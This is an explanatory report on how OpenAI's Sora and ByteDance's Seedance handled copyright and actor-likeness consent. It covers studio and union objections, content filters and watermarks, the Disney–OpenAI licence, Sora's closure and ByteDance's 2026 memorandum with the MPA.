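SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American screen actors, opposed OpenAI's opt-out policy on characters. Its president, Sean Astin, and its national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told members in a memo on 9 October, "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent." TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model* quoted the memo at length.

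An opt-out policy treats silence as consent, even though a person who stays silent may never have heard of the tool. Astin and Crabtree-Ireland wanted "affirmative, informed consent" for creative work, images, likenesses and voices, so that silence would count as refusal. Crabtree-Ireland also objected on practical grounds, telling NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

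The actors' union attacked a policy on copyrighted characters even though most actors don't own the copyright in the films they appear in. Astin and Crabtree-Ireland wrote that the policy "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry". Actors depend on studios being able to charge for what they make, even though the two sides bargain over how to divide the money.

The union did not oppose all digital copies. The same memo credited OpenAI for cameos, because users chose to make them. SAG-AFTRA had also told members about an agreement with Ethovox, a company owned and run by voice actors. Ethovox was building a voice model under the union's AI terms, and performers who licensed their voices to it would receive payment and protections.

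### What OpenAI conceded to Bryan Cranston

Sora users made videos of Bryan Cranston, who played Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, although he had never opted in. One showed him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson, according to The Verge's *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously*. Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, about the videos, and on 20 October they issued a joint statement with OpenAI, CAA, UTA and the Association of Talent Agents. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces the statement in full.

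OpenAI conceded that Sora had generated Cranston's voice and likeness without consent or compensation, and expressed regret for "these unintentional generations". It said it had strengthened its guardrails and promised to respond quickly to complaints. It also joined the others in backing the NO FAKES Act, a proposed national law on digital replicas, which Sam Altman said the company had already supported the year before.

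OpenAI did not concede that its policy had been wrong. The signatories agreed that it had required people to opt in from the start, so the failure was in enforcing that rule. The statement did not describe the stronger guardrails, offer Cranston any payment or mention fictional characters. Astin called it a "positive resolution" for this case but said that the policy must be "durable" and that the law should contain the same protections.

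Cranston was in a good position to get an answer because he is famous enough for people to notice a fake, and he had a union and a large agency behind him. A little-known actor is less likely to hear about a fake clip of themselves, and a filter built to recognise public figures may not recognise them.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and people who cannot consent

OpenAI's launch rules made no exception for dead people, who cannot record a cameo, yet users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reported that users also made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing from police. Another clip showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025).

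After Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained, OpenAI and the estate announced on 16 October that the company had paused depictions of him. OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but said that families should ultimately have control. Representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to exclude them. This opt-out policy was closer to OpenAI's first rule for copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob than to its opt-in rule for living people such as Bryan Cranston.

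*Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law school, noted that other famous historical figures remained available after the pause. King had an organised estate and a daughter, Bernice King, who is a lawyer and runs the King Center. Zelda Williams had publicly begged people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, Robin Williams, but a plea to users does not oblige OpenAI to act. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it was unclear whom OpenAI would count as a historical figure and whether each family would have to ask separately.

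OpenAI's free speech argument has some merit. A film-maker can portray King without his family's approval, and a rule that let heirs veto every depiction could block criticism and satire as well as cruelty. But Sora's clips were realistic enough for viewers to mistake them for real footage of King, which is a good reason to treat them more strictly than a biopic. Bernice King did not accept that the clips were speech worth protecting and called them "foolishness."

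Families' legal protection varies by state. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, while *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, points out that some states have no right of publicity. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that a company might therefore see "little legal downside" in waiting until somebody complains.

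### A voice from a photograph

ByteDance faced the consent problem in China before Hollywood responded to Seedance 2.0. During the test period, Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face but no recording of his voice. TechNode reported that the model produced speech that sounded almost exactly like him.

A photograph doesn't contain enough information to reproduce a particular person's voice. The model was most likely trained on videos of Pan, who publishes online, and had connected his face with his voice. If so, the feature would work best on people who appear in a lot of available footage, as most successful actors do. But this was only one test, and TechNode did not report results for people with little footage online.

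On Monday 9 February 2026, three days before the official launch, ByteDance suspended the feature. The operators of Jimeng, its video platform, said they would no longer accept realistic photos or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own image and voice before making a digital avatar, a check much like Sora's cameo.

### Tom Cruise against Brad Pitt

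The following day Ruairi Robinson, an Irish film-maker, posted a 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. He wrote that it came from a "2 line prompt" in Seedance 2.0. Rhett Reese, a leading Hollywood screenwriter, reposted it with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us", and the clip went viral, according to The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise*.

Robinson's account of how he made it may be incomplete. Kotaku (2026) reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in visual effects, found green-screen footage on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. Peterson suspected that the model had added famous faces and a new background to existing footage of a staged fight.

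If Peterson is right, the clip is weaker evidence for Reese's fear, since it still needed stunt performers and a camera crew. The complaint about consent applies whether the fight was generated from two lines of text or from footage of two stuntmen, because Cruise and Pitt never agreed to appear in it.

The clip also did more than any other to set off the studios' response. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* described Charles Rivkin's 12 February statement as a reaction to it. Rivkin complained about copyrighted works, but the clip most obviously took the likenesses of two actors, which no studio owns.

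A day later, SAG-AFTRA said that it "stands with the studios" and that the infringement included its members' voices and likenesses. It also said that Seedance "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". The Human Artistry Campaign, which lobbies for AI regulation on behalf of creators, called the launch "an attack on every creator around the world". It said that unauthorised deepfakes and voice clones violate "the most basic aspects of personal autonomy", an objection an actor could raise even to a flattering clip that took no work from them.

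### Where a studio's deal leaves an actor unprotected

Studios and performers agreed that developers should ask permission first and build effective filters. But a studio can be satisfied with a single payment for a character it owns, while each actor wants to decide whether their own face is used.

Disney's December 2025 licence to OpenAI covered more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" but excluded talent likenesses and voices, according to The Walt Disney Company. Executives of both companies assured SAG-AFTRA of this exclusion before they announced the deal, Crabtree-Ireland told Deadline in an interview that Gizmodo reported. The union still said it would "closely monitor" the arrangement, according to Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025). It had reason to do so because, although Disney had given no permission to use actors' faces, only OpenAI's filters could keep them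 out of clips, and those filters had already failed to keep Cranston's out.

Cartoon Brew observed that the deal protected live-action performers but not animators' work. Animators contribute a character's drawing and movement, which the studio normally owns and can license without asking them.

The MPA's agreement with ByteDance in August 2026 left actors in a less certain position. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) described a commitment to protect copyrighted film and television content. In the statements printed in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), Rivkin spoke of copyright and ByteDance's general counsel of "rightsholders", and neither mentioned performers. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* counted celebrity likenesses among the MPA's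 original complaints, so the safeguards may cover them, but neither party has disclosed what the safeguards are. Based on the published descriptions, ByteDance could honour the agreement and still allow another video of Cruise and Pitt fighting on a rooftop. ByteDance restricts such videos through a separate rule on real people.

Actors also have to protect themselves from the studios. When SAG-AFTRA sided with the studios against ByteDance in February, it was also negotiating a new contract with them, and AI was one of its priorities. Under the resulting four-year agreement, producers say they do not intend to use "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that copy no particular actor, in human roles unless they add "significant additional value" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*). A producer would have to show that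 a synthetic performer adds this value compared with both a union actor in person and a digital replica of that actor (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The contract binds producers who sign it, but not ByteDance, OpenAI or their users.

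## OpenAI's answer: more control for owners, then a Disney licence

On 29 September 2025, the day before Sora 2 came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that it would make videos of copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. OpenAI had begun notifying studios and talent agencies only the previous week, according to the Reuters summary by Babu (2025), *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out*. OpenAI changed the opt-out policy within days of the launch and licensed Disney's characters in December, but it closed Sora the following spring.

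### What OpenAI told Hollywood before the launch

OpenAI executives courted the film business in 2024, meeting Disney and other companies to discuss working together and to calm fears about the technology, Lee and Masunaga wrote. Before Sora 2, they held hardly any meetings and told studios about the opt-out policy "tersely", according to Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies*. Newcomer attributed this partly to a fear of leaks, since OpenAI had barely let most of its own employees try the app. The secrecy meant that studios had to decide which characters to protect before they had seen the product.

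People who did speak to OpenAI heard different versions of the rules. The Hollywood Reporter India quoted an executive who had compared notes with others as saying "we're all hearing different things". OpenAI told some that it would need an opt-in for both likenesses and characters, while others heard the opposite or never learned that OpenAI treated the two differently. WME first heard that its clients would have to opt out one by one, and later that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission, according to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*.

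OpenAI denies that it ever planned to include actors by default. The Journal's pre-launch report supports this denial, because it described the permission rule for public figures. But the executives' accounts suggest that OpenAI explained the rule badly.

There is less doubt about characters. OpenAI confirmed to The Guardian that no artist or studio could have a blanket opt-out, and it referred owners to a "copyright disputes form" (*OpenAI Promises More 'Granular Control' to Copyright Owners*). *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), an article from a Harvard law journal, explained that owners could ask OpenAI to block a specific character or flag a specific video.

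### Altman's post of 3 October

Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, defended the opt-out policy in an interview with Newcomer. He said it gave users freedom of creative expression and that OpenAI had to keep up with other companies doing the same. Bryn Mooser, founder of the AI film studio Asteria, called this "an insane take to have". Newcomer published Shetty's remarks on Friday 3 October, and a few hours later Sam Altman announced a policy change on his blog.

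In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised two changes "soon". The first was to give owners "more granular control over generation of characters", which he described as similar to the opt-in model for likeness, with additional controls. Owners could specify how people used their characters, "including not at all". Until then, an owner could only have a character blocked or leave it available. With finer controls, Paramount might, for example, let users put SpongeBob in a birthday greeting but not in a drug laboratory.

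Altman also announced a second change, a plan to share revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters. People were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and a clip costs the same to generate however many people watch it. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from video and would try giving some of it to these owners. He gave no percentage and said that the revenue-sharing model would take trial and error.

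He also admitted that some clips would get past the filters when they shouldn't, and that OpenAI would need several attempts to get the system working well.

Taken together, Altman's and Shetty's statements that week make a reasonable commercial case for OpenAI. Fans want to make things with the characters they love, and Altman called the result "interactive fan fiction". Some owners would welcome the attention and others would hate it, so a ban on everyone's characters would deny the first group attention they wanted. Owners also can't easily say what they would allow until they have seen what people make. Altman told reporters on 6 October that the public ignores OpenAI's technology when the company only talks about it, and takes notice only after a release. On this view, OpenAI had to launch to learn which controls to build, and would then offer owners those controls and a share of the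 income.

This is a good argument for offering owners a choice, but a weaker one for making the videos while they are still choosing. Altman wrote that "a lot of rightsholders" were very excited, but he named none of them.

He also did not mention copyright, infringement or the risk of a lawsuit. He presented the change as a response to feedback from users and owners, so OpenAI altered what Sora would do without conceding that it had ever needed permission. Studios had reason to care whether OpenAI conceded this, because a company can withdraw a product feature more easily than it can escape a legal duty.

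### Surprise or publicity stunt?

At the 6 October session, Altman said he hadn't expected such an outcry. He explained that OpenAI had a theory of how people would respond, but that video "felt more different to images than people expected" (Field, 2025, *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*).

Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, didn't believe OpenAI's account. On his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he wrote in *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025) that OpenAI's big launches come with "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get as much media coverage as possible. Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) that it "was absolutely not a press stunt." He described a deliberate process that involved consulting owners before and after the release.

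Lee had evidence of a pattern but no direct evidence of intent. The pattern does make Altman's surprise harder to believe. In March 2025 OpenAI had released an image generator that users promptly used to imitate Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and the company drew a good deal of criticism. Copyright doesn't protect a drawing style, so that episode carried less legal risk than SpongeBob. Still, OpenAI should have learned from it what users would do with a better tool, and that the owners would complain.

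### What changed in Sora, and whether it was opt-in

OpenAI made its first change, adding filters, on the same Friday that Altman published his post, TheWrap reported. Before that, Sora could produce whole episodes of *South Park*, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suddenly remembers that copyright law exists*.

Eight days after the launch, users were complaining that they could hardly make anything. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora now blocked Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, whose earliest versions are in the public domain. When the site's reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, Sora returned a warning about "similarity to third-party content", although Bram Stoker's 1897 novel is also in the public domain. Yet only days earlier the new filters had let through Godzilla and Disney's TIE fighters. These errors in both directions suggest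 that the filter blocked requests that resembled something famous and did not check a list of what owners had allowed.

Bloomberg Law described the new policy as a switch to opt-in. *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls*, a TechCrunch report from the day after the post, said only that Altman's words appeared to mean this. The caution was sensible because opt-in and opt-out differ in what happens when an owner says nothing, and Altman didn't address that.

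Sora's behaviour gives a partial answer. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it had guardrails to block "well-known characters", that reviewers were taking down videos that broke the updated policy, and that owners could ask for removals. For a character like SpongeBob, OpenAI now treated an owner's silence as a refusal. A filter for famous characters would probably not recognise an independent cartoonist's character, so the cartoonist would have to find the clip and complain, much as before. OpenAI had in effect adopted an opt-in policy for famous characters and kept an opt-out policy for the rest.

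OpenAI doesn't seem to have written either rule into its safety policy. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) sets out rules for living people, children and music that imitates existing works, but none for fictional characters.

OpenAI gave a clearer rule to software developers, who could build Sora 2 into their own products through its programming interface, or API. It offered them a preview on 6 October 2025, but when reporters asked that day how safeguards would work in the API, Altman gave no specific answer. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Video generation with Sora*, states that "Copyrighted characters and copyrighted music will be rejected." It lists no exception for developers who have the owner's permission, so on paper the rule was stricter than an opt-in policy. The guide doesn't show when the rule began or how well OpenAI enforced it.

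OpenAI wanted to relax the filters for ordinary users. Altman said that most user complaints were now about censorship, and that OpenAI would "find ways to allow more over time". Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said that official cameos for fictional characters were "on the roadmap" (Hart, 2025, *Fictional characters are (officially) coming to Sora as OpenAI manages copyright chaos*). Character cameos arrived on 29 October. Users could now turn a pet or a drawing into a reusable character, and OpenAI supplied five ready-made ones for Halloween, namely a ghost, a witch, a pumpkin head, Frankenstein and Dracula, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds character cameos and video stitching to its Sora generator*. Sora had blocked requests for Dracula three weeks earlier. OpenAI needed a studio's permission to offer anything from that studio's catalogue.

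### The Disney agreement

In October, legal experts told Lee and Masunaga that the studios might be protesting to push OpenAI into paying for licences. On 11 December 2025, Disney became the first large company to grant one for Sora, about two months after it told OpenAI to exclude all its works. The joint statement published by The Walt Disney Company gives these terms.

| Term | What the companies announced |
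|---|---|
| Characters | Over 200 from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, all of them animated, masked or creatures |
| Also included | Costumes, props, vehicles and well-known settings |
| Excluded | Actors' likenesses and voices |
| Length | Three years |
| Where | Sora and ChatGPT Images, with a selection of fans' Sora videos on Disney+ |
| Expected start | Early 2026 |
| Investment | Disney to put $1 billion into OpenAI and receive warrants for more shares |
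| Other business | Disney to build products with OpenAI's models and give ChatGPT to its employees |
| Conditions | Definitive agreements, board approvals and the usual closing conditions |

The list of characters included some whom actors play on screen, such as Han Solo and Luke Skywalker, but only in "animated or illustrated versions". A user could ask for a cartoon Han Solo but not for Harrison Ford. A good drawing of Han Solo resembles Ford, however, and the companies didn't explain how close a resemblance they would allow.

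A company that wants to use famous characters normally pays their owner, but in this deal Disney was going to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In return for the use of its characters, Disney would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. It would receive no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney's reward therefore depended on OpenAI becoming more valuable, and hardly at all on how many people made videos with its characters.

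The Disney deal differed considerably from Altman's October plan to share Sora's revenue with owners and hold everyone to the same standard. The December statement contains nothing about shared revenue, and few other owners had $1 billion to invest or enough famous characters to ask for warrants.

Disney's decision is nonetheless the best evidence for what Altman had said about owners, because it shows that at least one large owner wanted its characters in Sora. Robert Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said that the deal would put "imagination and creativity directly into the hands of Disney fans", which is close to Altman's pitch about fan fiction. But Disney agreed on the terms it had insisted on in its letter. It chose the characters and left out the actors, and Sora was to offer the characters only after Disney had given permission. The agreement therefore does not support the idea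 that OpenAI should have used them before getting that permission.

OpenAI also joined Disney in a general promise to respect content owners' rights in what its models produce, but it did not promise to ask every other owner before generating a character.

The agreement was not final when the companies announced it. Michael Traube of the law firm Hughes Hubbard later looked for a filed copy of the licence and couldn't find one. He assumed it was a "very, very light kind of agreement". The announced terms remain the main evidence of what Disney and OpenAI had agreed.

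### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, a day after publishing its post about using Sora safely, OpenAI announced it would shut down Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the developers' version followed on 24 September. OpenAI said it and Disney were also winding down their partnership, 103 days into a planned three-year term. The $1 billion investment would not go ahead, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026), and TheWrap's *RIP Sora* reported that Disney had dropped its plan to show Sora videos on Disney+.

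An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, that the company was closing Sora because demand for computing power was growing, and that the Sora researchers would now work on simulating the physical world to help develop robots. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) added that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that Sora used a significant amount. The spokesperson did not mention copyright, but a company has little reason to volunteer that a legal problem drove it out of a market, so the omission alone doesn't show whether copyright played a part.

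The Wall Street Journal then investigated and found the app in decline. Sora peaked at about a million daily users and fell to fewer than 500,000, while losing roughly a million dollars a day, according to Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day*. Downloads dropped by about 66% between November and February, and the app earned only $1.4 million to $2.1 million in its lifetime, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*.

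The revenue figure probably leaves out most of what Sora brought in. Most of that revenue came from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even so, a loss of a million dollars a day across fewer than 500,000 users comes to more than $2 per user per day, while a subscriber on the $20-a-month plan pays about 67 cents a day for everything ChatGPT offers.

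Estimates of the cost differ widely. Semafor cited a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and quoted an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". That is fifteen times the loss the Journal reported, and Sora earned too little for revenue to explain the difference. The two figures may describe different months, or one may be wrong. The Journal's is somewhat more reliable than an outside estimate because it came from a person familiar with the matter, but that person is a single unnamed source.

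Accounts of the Journal's investigation differ on how much copyright contributed to Sora's closure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* listed copyright issues among Sora's troubles, along with falling use and a worry inside OpenAI that low-quality, silly videos would damage its brand. But it called competition from Anthropic, which was doing well with coding tools, "the real nail in Sora's coffin". Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, wrote that OpenAI closed the app because it wanted the computing power for coding and business products based on its next model, not because of the bills or the liability for infringement. The two accounts are compatible if copyright made Sora less worth keeping but the shortage of computing power was the deciding reason to close it.

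OpenAI's other decisions fit that explanation. The Decoder reported that the company cancelled training runs for new video models, and *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that it dropped plans to put video generation inside ChatGPT. If its main worry had been copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob, OpenAI could have tightened its filter and kept Sora running. It could also have kept the developers' version, whose rules already banned such characters outright, but it closed that too.

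The timing also makes it less likely that copyright was the main reason OpenAI closed the Sora app. The studios' public complaints had peaked in October 2025, and no studio is known to have sued OpenAI over Sora. By March 2026 OpenAI had an agreement with Disney, previously one of its sharpest critics, and closing the app meant giving up that agreement and a promised $1 billion.

Copyright pressure may still have hurt Sora indirectly. Many early users came for famous characters, and the filters that OpenAI added after the studios complained blocked most of them. Some users immediately said the app had become useless. But Sora was still top of Apple's list of free apps on 8 October, after the first filters, and Sherwood News' *Hollywood talent agencies were blindsided by OpenAI's Sora* found it leading the charts a few weeks after the launch. The reported fall in downloads runs from November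 to February, which looks more like people tiring of a novelty than a reaction to one change in October. The published figures don't show how many users left because of the filters.

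## ByteDance's answer: promised safeguards, then an agreement with the MPA

ByteDance first replied to Hollywood on 15 February 2026, three days after it launched Seedance 2.0. Disney and Paramount had already sent it cease-and-desist letters. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, and over the next six months it delayed the model's international launch, added blocks and watermarks, and negotiated a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the Motion Picture Association (MPA). Because ByteDance explained itself far less than OpenAI had, much of its position can only be inferred from its actions.

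### The promise of 15 February

ByteDance gave a statement to the news agency AFP, which published it the next day in *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Screen Daily printed a slightly fuller version that the company had given the BBC. ByteDance said it "respects intellectual property rights", had "heard the concerns regarding Seedance 2.0" and was strengthening its "current safeguards" to prevent "the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness by users".

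ByteDance blamed the people who make the clips by including the words "by users". On this view, someone who asks for Darth Vader is misusing Seedance, and ByteDance is a toolmaker trying to stop them. If a court agreed, Disney could hold ByteDance liable only secondarily, for its users' infringement. ByteDance had therefore agreed to some of what the studios wanted without accepting that it had infringed anything itself.

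However, ByteDance conceded something to the studios by using the word "unauthorised". It did not claim that users were entitled to make clips of SpongeBob or that Paramount should have objected sooner. Nor did it appeal to creative freedom, as OpenAI had when defending its opt-out policy.

ByteDance gave no timetable and did not mention training. The European Commission's intellectual property helpdesk noted in March that the company had not explained what it would change.

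### The best case for ByteDance

ByteDance's words and conduct support a fuller defence than the one it gave. Seedance has many lawful uses, and the user decides whether to pursue one. A shopkeeper might upload photos of a jar of jam to make an advertisement, while someone else types SpongeBob's name. ByteDance supplies the same model to both, and only the second person chose to use Paramount's character.

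In mid-February, Seedance 2.0 was also still available only as a limited test version in China, AFP reported. ByteDance behaved fairly responsibly when it learned of misuse during the test, promised a remedy within three days and postponed the wider release. It could add that US copyright law does not generally apply to clips made on servers in China for users in China.

The studios have good replies to most of this. A user who types "Darth Vader" gets him only because the model has learned what he looks like. ByteDance could also have foreseen such requests, since SpongeBob had appeared widely on Sora four months earlier. It had announced an official launch on 12 February and put the model into consumer apps, so "test" is not a very accurate description.

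The argument about territory is stronger, but it has limits. People in the United States were watching the clips on social media, and some clips had millions of views worldwide. Netflix also accused a ByteDance account of promoting some of them. Once ByteDance offered the model to Americans, the argument would no longer apply to the clips it delivered inside the United States, so the company had a legal reason to install its filters before entering the American market.

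### The postponed launch

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 internationally in mid-March, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder summarised. Startups and larger companies would have used the model through ByteDance's BytePlus business platform, and consumers outside China through a separate app. ByteDance shelved both plans and set no new date while its lawyers dealt with the complaints and its engineers built safeguards.

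In their letter to ByteDance that month, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch dismissed the company's promises as "a delay tactic", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*. But ByteDance had already added filters in China, where paying customers complained that even harmless requests were being blocked. Sora's users had made the same complaint in October. The complaints suggest that ByteDance's filters were working, which is evidence against the senators' charge, but they don't show how many protected characters still got through.

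ByteDance also lost time in a competitive market by postponing. The delay is therefore better evidence than the February statement was that the company took seriously the studios, or at least the risk that they would sue.

### What ByteDance added for the CapCut release

ByteDance began the international release in late March, within days of OpenAI's announcement that it would close Sora. It added the model to CapCut, its video editor, as Dreamina Seedance 2.0. CapCut had more than 400 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026), but at first only paying users in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam got the model. ByteDance left out the United States and India.

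The company then expanded quickly to other regions, including Africa and the Middle East, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Atlas Cloud's *Is Hollywood Trying to Shut Down Seedance 2.0* (2026) dates the American release to 7 April. Atlas Cloud publishes the article for developers who might build on the model, so it is not a neutral source, but the date fits the other reports. If the date is right, Americans got the model only about two weeks after Brazilians.

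ByteDance described its new safeguards in CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*. Its safety and intellectual property teams had tested the model with an unnamed outside "redteaming" partner, a firm that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave. Some of the safeguards stop clips from being made, and others help people trace clips after they are made.

| Measure | What it does | Main limit |
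|---|---|---|
| Block on real faces | Refuses to make a video from an uploaded image or video that contains a real face | Applies to uploads |
| Block on protected characters | Refuses "unauthorized generation of intellectual property" | Has to recognise the character |
| Visible watermark | Tells viewers that AI made the clip | People can crop or cover it |
| Content credentials | Attach a record of the clip's origin to the file | Other sites may strip the record |
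| Invisible watermark | Hides a signal in the clip so that ByteDance can identify it elsewhere | Works only after the clip exists |
| Reports and monitoring | Let users flag clips, while ByteDance looks for violations itself | Depends on someone noticing |

CapCut described the block on faces as a restriction on user accounts "in this initial rollout", which left ByteDance room to relax it. Whether the block would have prevented Ruairi Robinson's clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt depends on how he made it. If he started from footage of two stuntmen, the block would have stopped the upload because the footage contained real faces. If he typed only two lines of text, as he wrote at the time, there was no upload to block, and ByteDance would have needed another filter to catch the actors' names or recognise their faces in the finished video.

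A watermark does not make an infringing clip of SpongeBob lawful. It becomes useful to a studio when the clip has moved to another site and nobody there knows which tool made it. The American Bazaar noted that the invisible watermark could help copyright owners with takedown requests. It might also help them in court by tying a clip to Seedance, although the studios would need ByteDance's cooperation if only ByteDance could read the mark.

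ByteDance probably had a reason besides Hollywood to add the labels. The Next Web pointed out that the European Union's AI Act was due to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated media from August 2026. ByteDance would have needed similar marks in Europe even if no studio had written to it.

The Next Web reported that early testers found the blocks incomplete. Like OpenAI, ByteDance did not publish figures on how often its filter stopped protected characters.

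### Blocks without a stated policy

ByteDance is not known to have announced either an opt-out or an opt-in policy for characters. It announced that it would block them.

The difference matters when an owner wants to permit use of its work, as Disney had with OpenAI. CapCut's promise to block "unauthorized" use leaves room for such permission, but ByteDance described no way to grant it. The closest it came was a promise of "direct collaboration with creatives and rightsholders" in CapCut's list, quoted in *Seedance 2.0*, an article on the film-making site No Film School. In context, ByteDance offered this collaboration as a way to improve the filter.

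ByteDance ended up treating copyright owners who don't come forward roughly as OpenAI did after October 2025. Its filter should refuse famous characters by default, but the owner of an obscure character still has to find clips of it and report them.

### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026, first in Jimeng and the paid version of Doubao. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) promoted it mainly for longer and more controllable videos. The model can make a 30-second clip in one pass, twice the previous maximum, and can extend it repeatedly into a video of several minutes. Users can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* announced a release to CapCut subscribers and described tools for editing a chosen character or moment within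 a video.

These features make filtering harder and more important. Users can upload up to 50 references, up from 15, and any of them might contain a protected character, so checking the written request covers less of what needs screening. A convincing video of several minutes could also compete with a studio's work more directly than a 15-second joke about SpongeBob.

On 12 August, the Hollywood trade publication Deadline reported research which found that the new version was blocking attempts to use studio property. WorldPing's short news brief *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* includes Deadline's headline and opening sentence, which describe the blocking as successful and contrast it with the uproar over Seedance 2.0. The brief does not identify the researchers or give the number of requests they tried, so it supports the claim that the filter had improved but cannot be used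 to estimate how well it worked.

A useful test of such a filter would measure the share of requests for protected characters that it refuses, including requests that rely on uploads. It would also measure the share of innocent requests refused by mistake, because a filter could block every request for Darth Vader by rejecting any character in a black helmet. ByteDance offers the model through several products, so the test would need to cover each one, since a result from Jimeng may not hold in CapCut.

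The trade association's own judgement arrived five days later.

### The memorandum of 17 August

The MPA and ByteDance announced their MOU on Monday 17 August, just under six months after the MPA's cease-and-desist letter. Talks had begun shortly after that letter, according to *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), Piracy Monitor's summary of the joint announcement. An MOU is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, and courts often will not enforce one as a contract.

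ByteDance and the MPA called their agreement a "shared framework" for keeping strong guardrails on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. It covers the models as offered through TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which runs TikTok in the United States, "among others". All four named services are for people outside mainland China. The list doesn't name BytePlus, or Doubao and Jimeng, where ByteDance first released Seedance 2.0. "Among others" may include them, and the parties said they would protect content "in markets worldwide", but a studio worried about clips made in China would want clearer wording.

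The main commitment ByteDance and the MPA disclosed is to keep cooperating, which MLex described as continued work on protections for copyrighted film and television content as the technology develops. Much of the practical change apparently came before they signed the agreement. According to the announcement, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro showed "continued advances in IP protections" over the versions that had prompted the February letter.

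In February, Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, accused ByteDance of operating "without meaningful safeguards". In August he said the two sides had worked for several months "to implement meaningful guardrails" and would "further fortify" them. The association also wrote on its responsible innovation page that ByteDance had taken its feedback and added new guardrails, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

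This is the best available evidence that the safeguards had improved. The MPA represents the companies that own the characters, and its staff had been looking for infringing clips since February. It had little reason to praise a filter that still freely allowed Spider-Man clips. But it also wanted a success to show other developers, and The Next Web expected the MPA to use the agreement as a template with every rival generator.

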